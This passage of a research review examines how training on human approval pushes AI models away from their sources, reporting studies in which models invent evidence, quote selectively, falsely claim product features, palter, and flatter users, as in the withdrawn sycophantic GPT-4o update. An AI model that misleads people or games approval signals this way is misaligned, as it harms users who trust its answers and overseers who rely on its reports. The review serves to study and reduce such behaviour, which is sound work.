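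Even a modest lead like this among raters can make a trained model give the invented answer much more often. RLHF usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the model's original behaviour. Ideal training then multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(difference in reward ÷ β). Suppose the model starts by inventing a refund for 5% of such customers and offers the exchange to the rest. With a lead of 27 points and a β of 10, the odds of inventing a refund rise by a factor of exp(2.7), or about 15, and the model now invents one for 44% of them.

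By the same inequality, an equally attractive invented claim that 40% of raters noticed would lose 12 points on average, so training would discourage it. Training on approval should therefore remove obvious errors but leave subtle ones, and raters may well conclude that the model has become more reliable.

### What removes the pressure

Raters can remove the advantage of inventing a refund by checking the policy. The advantage disappears once d, the share of raters who notice the invention, exceeds g ÷ p, which is the same 31% needed to change the result of the vote. Raters have to spot the problem as well as open the source. If half of them open the policy and 60% of those see that it contains no such refund, d is 30% and the invention still has a slight advantage.

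A developer can also reward support directly, for example by deducting w points whenever an automatic checker rejects an answer. If the checker rejects 75% of unsupported answers and 5% of supported ones, the invented answer loses on average 0.70w points more than the exchange answer, so a w of about 39 cancels its 27-point lead. However, training would then favour inventions that this checker tends to miss. If the checker caught only 25% of those, they would lose only about 8 points more than the exchange answer and would again score higher.

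Finally, there is no pressure if the addition pleases nobody. The gain g depends on the best answer the model could have given from the source alone. If the shop did offer refunds on opened goods, a model that read the policy correctly could please the customer without inventing anything. Better retrieval and reading can therefore reduce the pressure even if raters never check. But some additions please people whatever the source contains. Search Arena's voters, for instance, favoured answers with more citations even when the citations were irrelevant.

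### Long passages and three minutes

Wen and colleagues tested the argument on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens. For each question, they kept only the right option and the most tempting wrong one. LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023, had to choose an option and argue for it. They first trained it to imitate existing answers and arguments, then applied RLHF. One reward model was trained on 38,716 votes from a general chat site, and another on people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions.

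Thirty-five paid evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged answers the model gave to 250 questions before and after RLHF. They could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

| Source of the reward model's training data | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
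|---|---|---|---|
| General chat votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Judgements on QuALITY | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |

The model's correctness barely changed in either case. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the rise comes from more convincing arguments, not a different mix of questions. With the general reward model, 76% of the evaluators made more errors after RLHF, so the rise wasn't due to a few gullible people.

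The evaluators' comments show that the model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but that its inventions became harder to dismiss. Before RLHF, some of them were nonsensical or supported the other option. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model argued for the wrong option with made-up quotations full of economic statistics. The evaluator agreed, because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

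In another case, the model wrongly argued that the Belphins, a fictional people, were aliens and not robots. It quoted lines from the story that seemed to support this, and an evaluator accepted them as the evidence needed. Selective quotation is a particular problem for grounded systems, because a reader who checks the quotation will find it in the source. The model also contradicted itself less after RLHF. Before, it had sometimes begun by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error.

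As a control, Wen and colleagues trained another copy of the model with a reward only for choosing the right option. Its correctness improved, and its wrong answers misled the evaluators far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the misleading arguments. But because the control's reward did not encourage good explanations, its answers gave evaluators less help in recognising which were right, and they often marked them "unsure".

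These results depend heavily on the three-minute time limit. At an ordinary reading speed, a passage of 5,000 tokens takes about a quarter of an hour, so the evaluators could read perhaps a fifth of it. They used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and would surely have caught more errors with more time. But most users of a search assistant spend less than three minutes checking an answer against its source, and Wen and colleagues note that voters on chat sites may spend about a minute on each comparison.

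### The missing passages

The model's size mattered less than the text it was given. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the experiment's code while trying to build on it, and describe them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). During RLHF, the reward models received the question, the options and the model's argument, but not the passage. The answering model received only roughly the first 482 tokens of the passage, about a tenth of the typical length. GPT-4o, asked to check these fragments, rated 86% to 88% of them as insufficient to settle the question.

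In the inequality, d was zero during training because a reward model that can't see the passage can't penalise an invented quotation, and g was high because the answering model usually had no supported answer to give instead. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, so it was no longer trying to answer the questions and was learning only to argue for that letter.

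They then gave both models the whole passage, which required Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read longer texts. They also had it reason before answering, and told the reward model to distrust any quotation that did not match the passage word for word. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose, whereas it had not improved in the original experiment.

Chandna and colleagues cut the texts again and kept the other changes, to see how much of the gain came from the passage. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage explains most of the gain. In their rerun of the original code, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but this time it didn't. The newer model or the new prompts must have removed that part of the effect, and they didn't have the computing time to find out which.

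Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that they had left the information out deliberately, since real raters can't check long documents either. Chandna and colleagues reply that the paper never mentions this. That is nearly right, but an appendix does list the inputs for each stage of training, and the list omits the passage. Few readers would infer from this that the model had seen only a fragment.

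The rerun weakens Wen and colleagues' claim that ordinary RLHF misleads people, because a competent developer would give the model its documents. The result is still consistent with the inequality, under which the pressure should shrink when the reward model can check answers and the answering model has a true answer to give. In the original human study, evaluators had the passage and still accepted far more wrong answers from a model trained against a judge that lacked it. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat that study, so it is unknown whether the remaining 28% of wrong answers in the corrected version became more convincing.

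### A product table that the customer can't see

Two 2025 papers avoid the missing-passage problem because the model had its source throughout. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a shopping assistant answers a customer's questions about three products. Its source is a table of eight features for each product. The customer sees at most the price, much like someone who asks about a returns policy without reading it.

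The researchers trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on preferences between pairs of conversations. Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer and chose the more satisfying conversation before learning whether the purchase had worked out. As training went on, satisfaction rose but the customers' actual results got worse. Customers scored −1 for buying a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product at the lowest price. With Llama-2-7B, the average score ended below zero, so customers would have done better on average to buy nothing.

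In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) then measured the trained assistants' claims. They took the cheapest product in each scenario and changed only its entry for the feature the customer had asked about. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B.

| Entry for the feature | Assistant claimed it, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
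| Absent or unsuitable | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Both kinds of unfaithfulness increased. The model made more claims about unspecified features, which are baseless additions, and more claims that absent features were present, which contradict the source. Its answers to multiple-choice questions about the same facts suggested that it could still read the table but no longer relied on it when talking to customers. Meanwhile, the share of conversations with the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

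This is the clearest evidence that training on approval can pull a model away from a source it has been given. It is also close to a worst case. The raters couldn't see the table, so d was near zero, and the researchers chose the cheapest product because a false claim about it would please the customer most. The models were also small, and a language model stood in for the raters. The result shows that training on approval can have a strong effect, but a system whose raters see the sources should drift from them less.

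Some of the new errors would also pass an entailment check. After training, the assistant more often made statements that are true but misleading, which Liang and colleagues call paltering. In one of their tests, an investment assistant mentions a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risk. After training, paltering harmed customers more than any other tactic the paper measured, lowering their results by 0.89 on the scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.49 before training. The labels for these tactics are uncertain, because a language model assigned them and people who did the same task agreed with one another only slightly.

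*RLHS* also tests a version of training in which a model simulated the purchase and showed the rater whether the product met the customer's requirement before the rater chose between conversations. This gave raters a good chance of catching a false claim about the feature. Satisfaction and the customers' results rose together, and the assistant admitted when no product had the feature. People in an online study also got better results from the assistant trained this way and were more satisfied with it.

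The method works because a bad purchase reveals the error, but errors in answers about documents often go unnoticed. A reader who gets a wrong date in an answer about a long report may never find out, so showing raters an outcome would not help. They would have to see the relevant passage.

### Training on instructions instead of votes

Faithfulness can fall even when training doesn't use human approval. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good replies to a wide range of requests. They first trained LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, to answer questions from passages and summarise articles, then trained it on public collections of instructions and replies.

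The second stage raised the model's instruction-following score, as judged by GPT-4, from 0.30 to 0.74. Its faithfulness fell from 0.82 to 0.55 on tasks where it writes its own sentences from a document, but only slightly on tasks where the answer is a short phrase from the passage.

Wu and colleagues also tried the reverse order. They took Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B that already followed instructions, and trained it on the document tasks. It became more faithful, but its instruction-following score dropped by 37.9%, from 0.79 to 0.49.

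Length could explain part of both results, since instruction tuning makes answers longer and document training makes them shorter. Longer answers have more room for errors, and judges often prefer them. Wu and colleagues therefore compared answers no longer than the reference answer with answers at least 100 tokens longer. Instruction tuning reduced faithfulness in both groups, but more in the long answers. For the reverse order, the loss in instruction-following shrank from 36.8% to 22.0% when they looked only at replies whose length had hardly changed. Length therefore seems to explain some of that loss, but not most of it.

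The faithfulness measures are a bigger concern, because they favour copying. Short answers score 1 if their exact words appear in the passage and 0 otherwise, so a correct answer in a full sentence would usually get 0. Vicuna scored only 0.10 before it had any document training, partly because it wasn't following the required format. For longer answers, Wu and colleagues used the simpler version of SummaC, which tends to give lower scores to sentences that combine several facts. Instruction tuning encourages a model to rephrase and explain, so some of the fall from 0.82 to 0.55 may reflect that change of style. The answers' overlap with the reference answers hardly changed (0.34 before and 0.32 after), which is consistent with this explanation. No people checked the answers, so the size of the real drop is unclear.

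Wu and colleagues also measured the two skills on different tasks, testing instruction-following on requests without documents and faithfulness on requests with them. They had removed every instruction that came with a document from the training data, so the model was trained only on open-ended replies with no source to be faithful to. The experiment shows that training on one skill alone can damage another, but not that a faithful answer is less helpful than an unfaithful one to the same question.

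The repair supports this reading. Simply mixing the two kinds of training data recovered most of both skills. Wu and colleagues then improved on the mixture with a form of rejection sampling that they call RESET:

1. Take the model trained on mixed data and have it write several answers to each of a sample of training questions, with different amounts of randomness.
2. Score each answer for task performance, and add twice its score for faithfulness (if the question came with a document) or instruction-following (if it did not).
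3. Keep the highest-scoring answer to each question.
4. Train the model briefly on the answers that remain.

| Further training given to Vicuna-7B | Faithfulness, longer answers | Faithfulness, short answers | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Document tasks only | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Both kinds of data, mixed | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Mixed data, then RESET with 8,000 answers | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
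| Mixed data, then RESET with 2,000 better answers | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

For the last row, the researchers generated twice as many candidates and kept fewer of them. The resulting model scored within 0.02 of the original Vicuna on instruction following and was apparently more faithful than the model trained on documents alone.

That last comparison calls for some caution because the same measures chose the training answers and graded the finished model. If SummaC gives higher scores to copied sentences, RESET will select them for training, and the finished model will score higher for copying. Wu and colleagues tested the model on datasets it had not trained on, which guards against memorising particular documents but not against overfitting to the checker. A checker used as a reward can miss errors, just as a hurried rater can. The evidence that instruction-following recovered after mixing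 is stronger, since it doesn't depend on SummaC.

### Correcting votes for false answers

In a more recent experiment, *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) changed the recorded preferences themselves. The experiment tests factuality without sources, so it bears on grounding only by analogy. The researchers began with a public collection of about 80,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as preferred. GPT-4o-mini labelled every answer as factual or not. When the preferred answer was false and the rejected one was true, the researchers swapped them. In their example, a rater prefers a fluent answer naming Sydney as the capital of Australia to a plain one naming Canberra, and the swap makes the Canberra answer the preferred one.

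They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the answering model on the pairs without a separate reward model. For each pair, DPO computes a margin m:

m = log [P(preferred) ÷ P(rejected)] in the trained model − log [P(preferred) ÷ P(rejected)] in the starting model

Training raises m, which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The training signal from a pair weakens as its m grows. Chaduvula and colleagues subtract a constant λ from m when the preferred answer is true and the rejected one is false. The signal from these pairs then stays strong until m is well above λ, so the model learns more from them than from pairs that differ only in style.

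The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality. The researchers tested the swap alone on five of the seven models.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | DPO with swapped pairs | Swapped pairs and λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 8.2% |
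| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | – | 11.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | – | 30.0% |

Ordinary preference training made five of the seven models less factual, though some of the increases in error rate are small enough to be chance. The swap is the most informative step because it changes only which answer wins when raters had preferred a false one. It lowered the error rate in all five models, which is good evidence that votes for false answers caused some of the errors. The effect may be larger here than in an ordinary product, because Chaduvula and colleagues added false answers of their own and rebalanced the pairs by truth, so their data may contain more votes for false answers than people would normally cast.

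On these questions, all seven models scored higher for helpfulness after the full method than after ordinary DPO. Qwen2-7B, for example, went from 7.33 to 8.01 out of 10. On AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 requests, the differences were mostly tiny. Qwen3-8B became slightly worse there in both respects, with helpfulness falling from 8.21 to 8.00 and the error rate rising from 1.7% to 3.0%. Chaduvula and colleagues describe a trade-off between this model's helpfulness and its large gain in factuality, but that gain was on the first set of questions.

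GPT-4o-mini labelled the training data and also graded both qualities, so the agreement between the two sets of grades is weaker evidence. A judge biased against a certain style may mark it down as both false and unhelpful. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which don't depend on this judge's grades, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 50.0% to 47.2% after ordinary DPO but rose to 58.5% with the full method.

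A grounded version would label each answer as supported or unsupported by its documents and swap the pairs in the same way. Labelling support is in some ways easier, because the labeller has the source and doesn't need to know whether the answer is true. But a single label for a whole answer, like a pass-or-fail benchmark, doesn't show how much of the answer is unsupported. The labels that Chaduvula and colleagues used have the same weakness, and they instructed the labeller to fail answers that were vague or incomplete as well as false ones.

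### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that agreed with users too readily, even validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. It began to withdraw the update three days later. Companies rarely explain how user feedback changed a product, but OpenAI did so in this case, which concerns flattery rather than grounding.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes in the update, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies. The account gives no measurements, and because OpenAI made several changes at once, it can't show how much the ratings contributed.

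The same thing could happen to a reward for support. In the headphones example, a deduction of 39 points was enough to cancel the invented answer's lead of 27. If the developer added a second approval signal that also favoured the invented answer by 27 points, the lead would grow to 54 and the same deduction would no longer be enough.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the model's flattery, and none of them measured it directly. The update did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company trusted the users' reaction and released the update. A trial that measures approval can't reveal a fault caused by training for approval, because the same preferences produce both the training signal and the test result.

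In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. For a grounded system, even long-term dissatisfaction might appear too late or never, since users who don't discover an error have no reason to be dissatisfied. OpenAI's change to its release process is more relevant. Before that change, it used its hallucination tests mostly to track progress and did not let them directly block a release. It promised to start treating hallucination as a possible reason to hold a model back, even when user trials look good.

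## Experiments that try to raise both

Methods that make answers more faithful often make them less useful, as happened when Wu and colleagues trained Vicuna on document tasks alone. This could mean that the two aims conflict, or only that the method was poor. Their fix, rejection sampling, suggests that the method was at fault, but it relied on a checker that tends to favour copied sentences. To tell which explanation is right, we need to know how much faithfulness a model could gain just by copying more.

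### Faithfulness at equal copying

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, tested this on summaries. They measured copying as the share of a summary's words that come from the source, much like K-Precision. They sorted the training examples for a headline-writing task into four equal groups by this measure and trained a separate copy of the same model on each group. Three crowdworkers judged whether each model's headlines for 200 articles were faithful.

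| Model's training examples | Copying | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Least copying | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second group | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third group | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% |

A line through these four points shows how faithful a model can be, without any special method, at each level of copying. A new method counts as an improvement only if its point is above the line.

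Take two systems. Loss Truncation, which drops the training examples that a model finds hardest to predict, was 87.2% faithful. An ordinary model trained on all the data managed 83.3%, so this looks like a gain of about four points. But Loss Truncation copied 79.6% of its words, and at that level the line is at

86.7 + (79.6 − 73.6) ÷ (86.9 − 73.6) × (89.2 − 86.7) = 87.8

which puts Loss Truncation 0.6 points below it. The other system is Ladhak and colleagues' own selector. It takes a headline from each of the four models and picks the one that copies least among those that a trained checker accepts as faithful. It was only 84.2% faithful, but it copied just 64.6% of its words. The line there is at

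79.5 + (64.6 − 60.6) ÷ (73.6 − 60.6) × (86.7 − 79.5) = 81.7

so the selector is 2.5 points above it.

Ladhak and colleagues conclude that earlier methods had gained faithfulness mostly by copying more, but their figures support a weaker claim. The ordinary model copied 76.1% of its words and was already 3.8 points below the line. Loss Truncation's extra copying corresponds to only about 0.6 points on the line, so most of its gain must have another cause. Loss Truncation failed the test because it did no better than a model trained on examples that copy more. The selector's lead isn't certain, since each figure has a margin of error of at least 2.7 points. However, the selector also beat the line on a second dataset, of how-to guides.

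The best evidence that the conflict is avoidable comes from an experiment that used human judgements to select headlines. For each article, the researchers took the headline that crowdworkers judged most faithful out of four, favouring those that copied less. Faithfulness rose to 98.0% while copying fell to 63.6%. The faithfulness figure is somewhat inflated, because chance errors in the votes can get a headline selected. Still, for nearly every article, at least one of the four models had written a faithful headline, and the difficulty was in recognising it.

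An answer that copies less isn't necessarily more useful. In the headphones example, the exchange answer and the invented answer both copy less of the policy than the copied answer does.

### Changing what the model reads

In 2023, researchers tested the effect of retrieval with three sizes of PaLM, a Google language model. They used 100 conversations, each ending in a question with a known source page. An NLI model scored how well each reply was supported. For usefulness, PaLM itself rated whether the reply made sense in the conversation, after the researchers had matched its ratings to human ones.

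One experiment simulated a shortage of input space by replacing earlier turns of the conversation with more of the source. The replies were better supported by the source but made less sense. The researchers inferred that retrieving more passages would often have the same effect when space is short. Models now accept far longer texts, so this conflict has mostly disappeared.

Larger models did better on the two scores combined. Reducing the randomness of the wording helped about as much as moving up to the next model size. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, matched the ordinary replies of the largest, with 540 billion, when it wrote seven replies to each question and software kept the best-supported one that made sense. However, the replies were chosen and graded with the same automatic scores, and people rated only 400 replies from an early pilot.

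Many developers now save money by shortening the retrieved text before passing it to the model. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared ways of doing this on 944 ambiguous factual questions. One system summarised the passages to about 8% of their length. Citation precision was 86% when an NLI model checked the answers against these summaries, but 12% when it checked them against the original passages. Selecting whole sentences instead kept precision between 43% and 49%, close to the 51% for uncut passages, but the answers contained fewer of the expected facts.

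The 12% may be too low, because software had to find the original sentences behind each summary and gave no credit when it couldn't. The same NLI model did both the searching and the scoring, and no people checked its results. Still, a reader who clicks on a citation lands on the original page, so a developer who checks only the summaries could miss most of the problem.

### Planning the answer first

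A model might balance faithfulness and helpfulness better if it decided what to include before writing. In *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue* (2024), Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues tested this on conversations about Wikipedia passages. A small model first wrote a plan and then a reply based on it. The plan was a list of keywords, a set of features (such as how closely to follow the passage), or both. Helpfulness here meant specificity, which is how well the reply fitted what the other person had just written.

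A second model then edited the plan up to nine times to raise the automatic scores for support and specificity. The table gives the harmonic mean of the two scores before and after editing. The automatic and human columns use different scales, so only the changes are comparable.

| Plan | Automatic scores | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 0.455 → 0.479 | 0.822 → 0.811 |
| Features | 0.466 → 0.490 | 0.787 → 0.787 |
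| Both | 0.456 → 0.481 | 0.792 → 0.776 |

Editing raised the automatic score for every type of plan, but it didn't raise the human score for any of them. The automatic measure of specificity came from a dialogue model that gives high scores to short, bland replies, which probably explains the increase. In one example, the original reply expressed uncertainty, then added that iguanas vary in length. Editing changed it to "yes they can range in length including their tail", which is shorter but no more helpful. Without editing, keyword planning scored 0.822 with human raters and the same model with no plan scored 0.816, which was not a significant difference.

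*Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) reports a better result for a different kind of plan, in which the model chooses its supporting text before it writes. Human raters found more of the sentences supported in its long answers than in those from an established method that adds citations during writing, with no loss of fluency or helpfulness. For summaries of several documents, the established method's citations were more accurate, but it left twice as many sentences without any. A plan made of source text may be harder to game than one adjusted to raise an automatic score.

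### Training a model on its own errors

Language models contain many attention heads, components that determine which earlier words influence the next one. Some of them, called retrieval heads, mainly copy information from the supplied text. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, found that switching these heads off made a model's long answers less faithful, with errors much like those it makes naturally. They used this to create training data:

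1. Switch off 100 retrieval heads and let the model write unfaithful answers.
2. Train the model on both faithful and unfaithful answers, with a marker at the start of each showing which kind it is.
3. When a user asks a question, compute a score for each possible next word under both markers. Add 1.2 times the "faithful" score and subtract 0.2 times the "unfaithful" one.

Tests of this method used five sets of questions that call for long answers, with documents that contained enough information to answer them. With the method, 82.4% of Llama-2-7B's statements were supported according to MiniCheck, compared with 73.0% after ordinary training on faithful answers only. Automatic quality scores, which compare answers with human-approved reference answers, rose on two sets and fell on three. On questions from the Reddit forum for simple explanations, the share of expected facts included in the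 answers fell from 47.9% to 42.1%.

Human annotators judged the larger 13-billion-parameter model more favourably. They rated 87.5% of its output fully supported, compared with 76.8% after ordinary training, and their completeness rating rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5. The human and automatic measures of completeness can disagree because the annotators checked for relevant information from the documents, while the automatic score was based on facts in one reference answer. Neither measure included the views of the people who had asked the questions.

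The main results also don't control for copying. A method built around the heads that copy text could well make a model copy more, and both MiniCheck and human annotators would then mark more of its statements as supported. Without the equal-copying test, we can't tell how much of the ten-point gain is due to better writing.

### Answering the unspoken questions

Someone who asks what dependency injection is (a way of giving a piece of code the components it needs from outside) may also need to know what a dependency is. Ordinary retrieval finds passages only for the question as asked, so the model fills in the rest from memory. Sovrano and Bacchelli (2026), in *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, propose a remedy called chain-of-illocution prompting. The name comes from a philosophical theory in which explaining something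 includes answering the listener's unspoken questions. The method works as follows:

1. Before anyone asks anything, a model reads each paragraph of a textbook and writes questions that the paragraph answers. One Java textbook produced 40,737 of them.
2. When a user asks something, software finds the 25 stored questions closest in meaning and adds simple ones of the form "What is X?".
3. It searches the textbook for passages on each question and discards any question without a supporting passage.
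4. It keeps the five questions with the best-matching passages. For dependency injection, one of these was "What is the Dependency Inversion Principle?".
5. The answering model receives the user's question, the five extra questions and the passages for each. The prompt asks it to combine the most relevant passages into one concise explanation, with a page reference for every statement.

Sovrano and Bacchelli tried this with six models from 2023 and 2024 on 90 popular Stack Overflow questions, using textbooks on three programming languages. They split each explanation into clauses and calculated the share with a close match in the textbook. The table gives this share for the median explanation.

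| Model | Ordinary retrieval | With the extra questions | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 33% | 55% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 52% | 30% |
| Llama 3 70B | 33% | 46% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 35% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 29% | about 33% | about 14% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | about 24% | 8% |

We calculated part of the last two rows ourselves. The paper also gives 33% for GPT-4o with the extra questions, but that is inconsistent with both the reported rise of 8% and the average across the six models. The gain for GPT-4o wasn't statistically significant, and Mixtral's was weak.

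The average rose from about 30% to 41%, a relative increase of 34%, but around three-fifths of a typical explanation still had no close match in the textbook. Even for the best model, 45% was unmatched.

Not all of that is unfaithful. The measure counts two clauses as a match if their numerical representations have a similarity of 0.7 or more, which isn't the same as entailment. A new code example that correctly applies the textbook may not match anything in it, and a clause that reverses the textbook's meaning may still match. The extra questions also bring in extra passages, which could explain part of the gain. But Sovrano and Bacchelli saw little difference when they changed the number of passages in the ordinary system, so the questions themselves probably matter.

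Following the textbook closely sometimes made answers worse. When the retriever missed a rare mention of "yourself", a command in the language Pharo, the smaller models wrongly told the user that the command didn't exist. The larger models usually avoided this mistake by answering from memory.

### What the users could notice

Sovrano and Bacchelli also tested whether the extra questions made explanations less satisfying. They recruited 220 people with programming experience and kept 165 after removing those who answered too quickly or gave every explanation full marks. Of these, 90 rated explanations from GPT-3.5 and 75 rated explanations from GPT-4o. Each participant saw six Stack Overflow questions, each with its accepted answer and three explanations: one written without the textbook, one with ordinary retrieval, and one with the extra questions. Participants rated each explanation from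 0 to 10 for satisfaction, relevance and correctness.

The ratings for ordinary retrieval and for the extra questions looked similar, and no test showed a significant drop. Neither version scored significantly higher than explanations written without the textbook. With GPT-4o, for example, using the textbook raised the median correctness rating by only 0.25 points.

The clearest difference was between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. A randomly chosen participant who rated GPT-3.5 was more satisfied than a randomly chosen one who rated GPT-4o about 59% of the time. GPT-3.5 also followed the textbook more closely, but Sovrano and Bacchelli think GPT-4o scored lower because it made poor use of the information it was given. Different people rated the two models, which could also have contributed.

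The paper's conclusion that the method does not compromise satisfaction is too strong, because failing to find a drop doesn't show that there was none. With 75 people, a study like this would miss a drop of 0.3 standard deviations about one time in five. A better test would set the largest acceptable loss in advance, say half a point, and check whether the results rule it out.

Participants may also have rated the explanations too quickly to reveal a small loss. The filter accepted anyone who spent at least six minutes on 18 explanations, an average of 20 seconds each, although a typical explanation was 212 to 295 words long. The researchers had also removed the page references and did not supply the textbook, so participants couldn't tell which explanation was better grounded. The study provides some evidence that closer adherence to the textbook didn't make the explanations noticeably worse,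 but it couldn't measure whether learners benefit from being able to check them.

### Additions that readers can recognise

Some of what a model adds from memory is useful, and a product could keep it as long as readers can see where it came from. In the headphones example, the shop's assistant might add, "This isn't in our policy, but some manufacturers also accept returns." The customer gets another option to look into without mistaking it for one of the shop's rules.

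Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*, trained models to cite both documents and their own knowledge. One of their questions asks for the capital of the country where the Treaty on European Union was signed. The model cites a document showing that the treaty was signed in Maastricht, in the Netherlands. It then adds from memory that the Dutch capital is Amsterdam, and marks this as its own knowledge with a confidence of 0.8.

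This helped most when the documents lacked the answer but the model knew it. Llama 3.1 8B answered 62.2% of such questions correctly, compared with 48.6% for a method that could cite only documents. Llama 3.1 70B answered 75.6% correctly, compared with 56.1%. Prompting alone gave 49.3% for the 8B model and 57.3% for the 70B model, so nearly all of the gain came from training. The stated confidence differed from the actual accuracy by about 0.1 on average.

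The labels were sometimes wrong. On questions that the 8-billion-parameter model couldn't answer unaided, 5.4% of the references it labelled as its own knowledge contained the answer, which it had presumably taken from the documents. With prompting alone, the figure was 14.3%. This is less serious than inventing a source, but it hides from readers a page they could have checked. Shen and colleagues measured usefulness only as automatically scored accuracy. Three people checked whether the scores agreed with human judgement, but nobody tested whether readers understood the labels or relied on them sensibly.

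The closest evidence from readers comes from a small experiment by Łajewska and Balog, in which accurate notes about an answer's sources or coverage helped crowdworkers choose the better answer. Labels can also make a product less popular, since Li and Aral's coloured warnings lowered trust even though the answers were the same.

A partial answer needs no special label. "For opened items the policy offers an exchange for the same model and does not mention a refund" tells the customer everything the policy contains on the subject and where it stops. The notes on coverage in Łajewska and Balog's experiment served a similar purpose. Developers need to score such answers carefully, though, because an entailment check tends to reject statements about what a document leaves out, and a model trained on that check alone would learn to avoid making them.

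Sometimes it is better for the assistant to respond with a question. If a customer asks about returning headphones without saying whether the box is open, the assistant can ask, because the policy treats opened and unopened goods differently. Asking whether the customer kept the packaging would wrongly suggest that the policy has a rule about that.

In *RAC*, Kebir, Guigue and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask only questions that the retrieved passages support. They first taught it to write clarifying questions from a query and its passages, then used DPO to make it prefer these to plausible questions that strayed from the passages. Before the DPO training, the model responded to a query about the television series *Family Guy* by asking about season 17, which the passages didn't mention.

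GPT-4 compared questions from before and after the second stage on four datasets. It preferred the later ones on all four, and the difference was significant on three. On one set of web searches, it preferred the later question 28.9% of the time and the earlier one 20.6%, and called the rest ties. Kebir and colleagues assumed that every query was ambiguous and didn't test the questions on users, so we don't know how often people would welcome being asked or whether their replies would lead to better answers.
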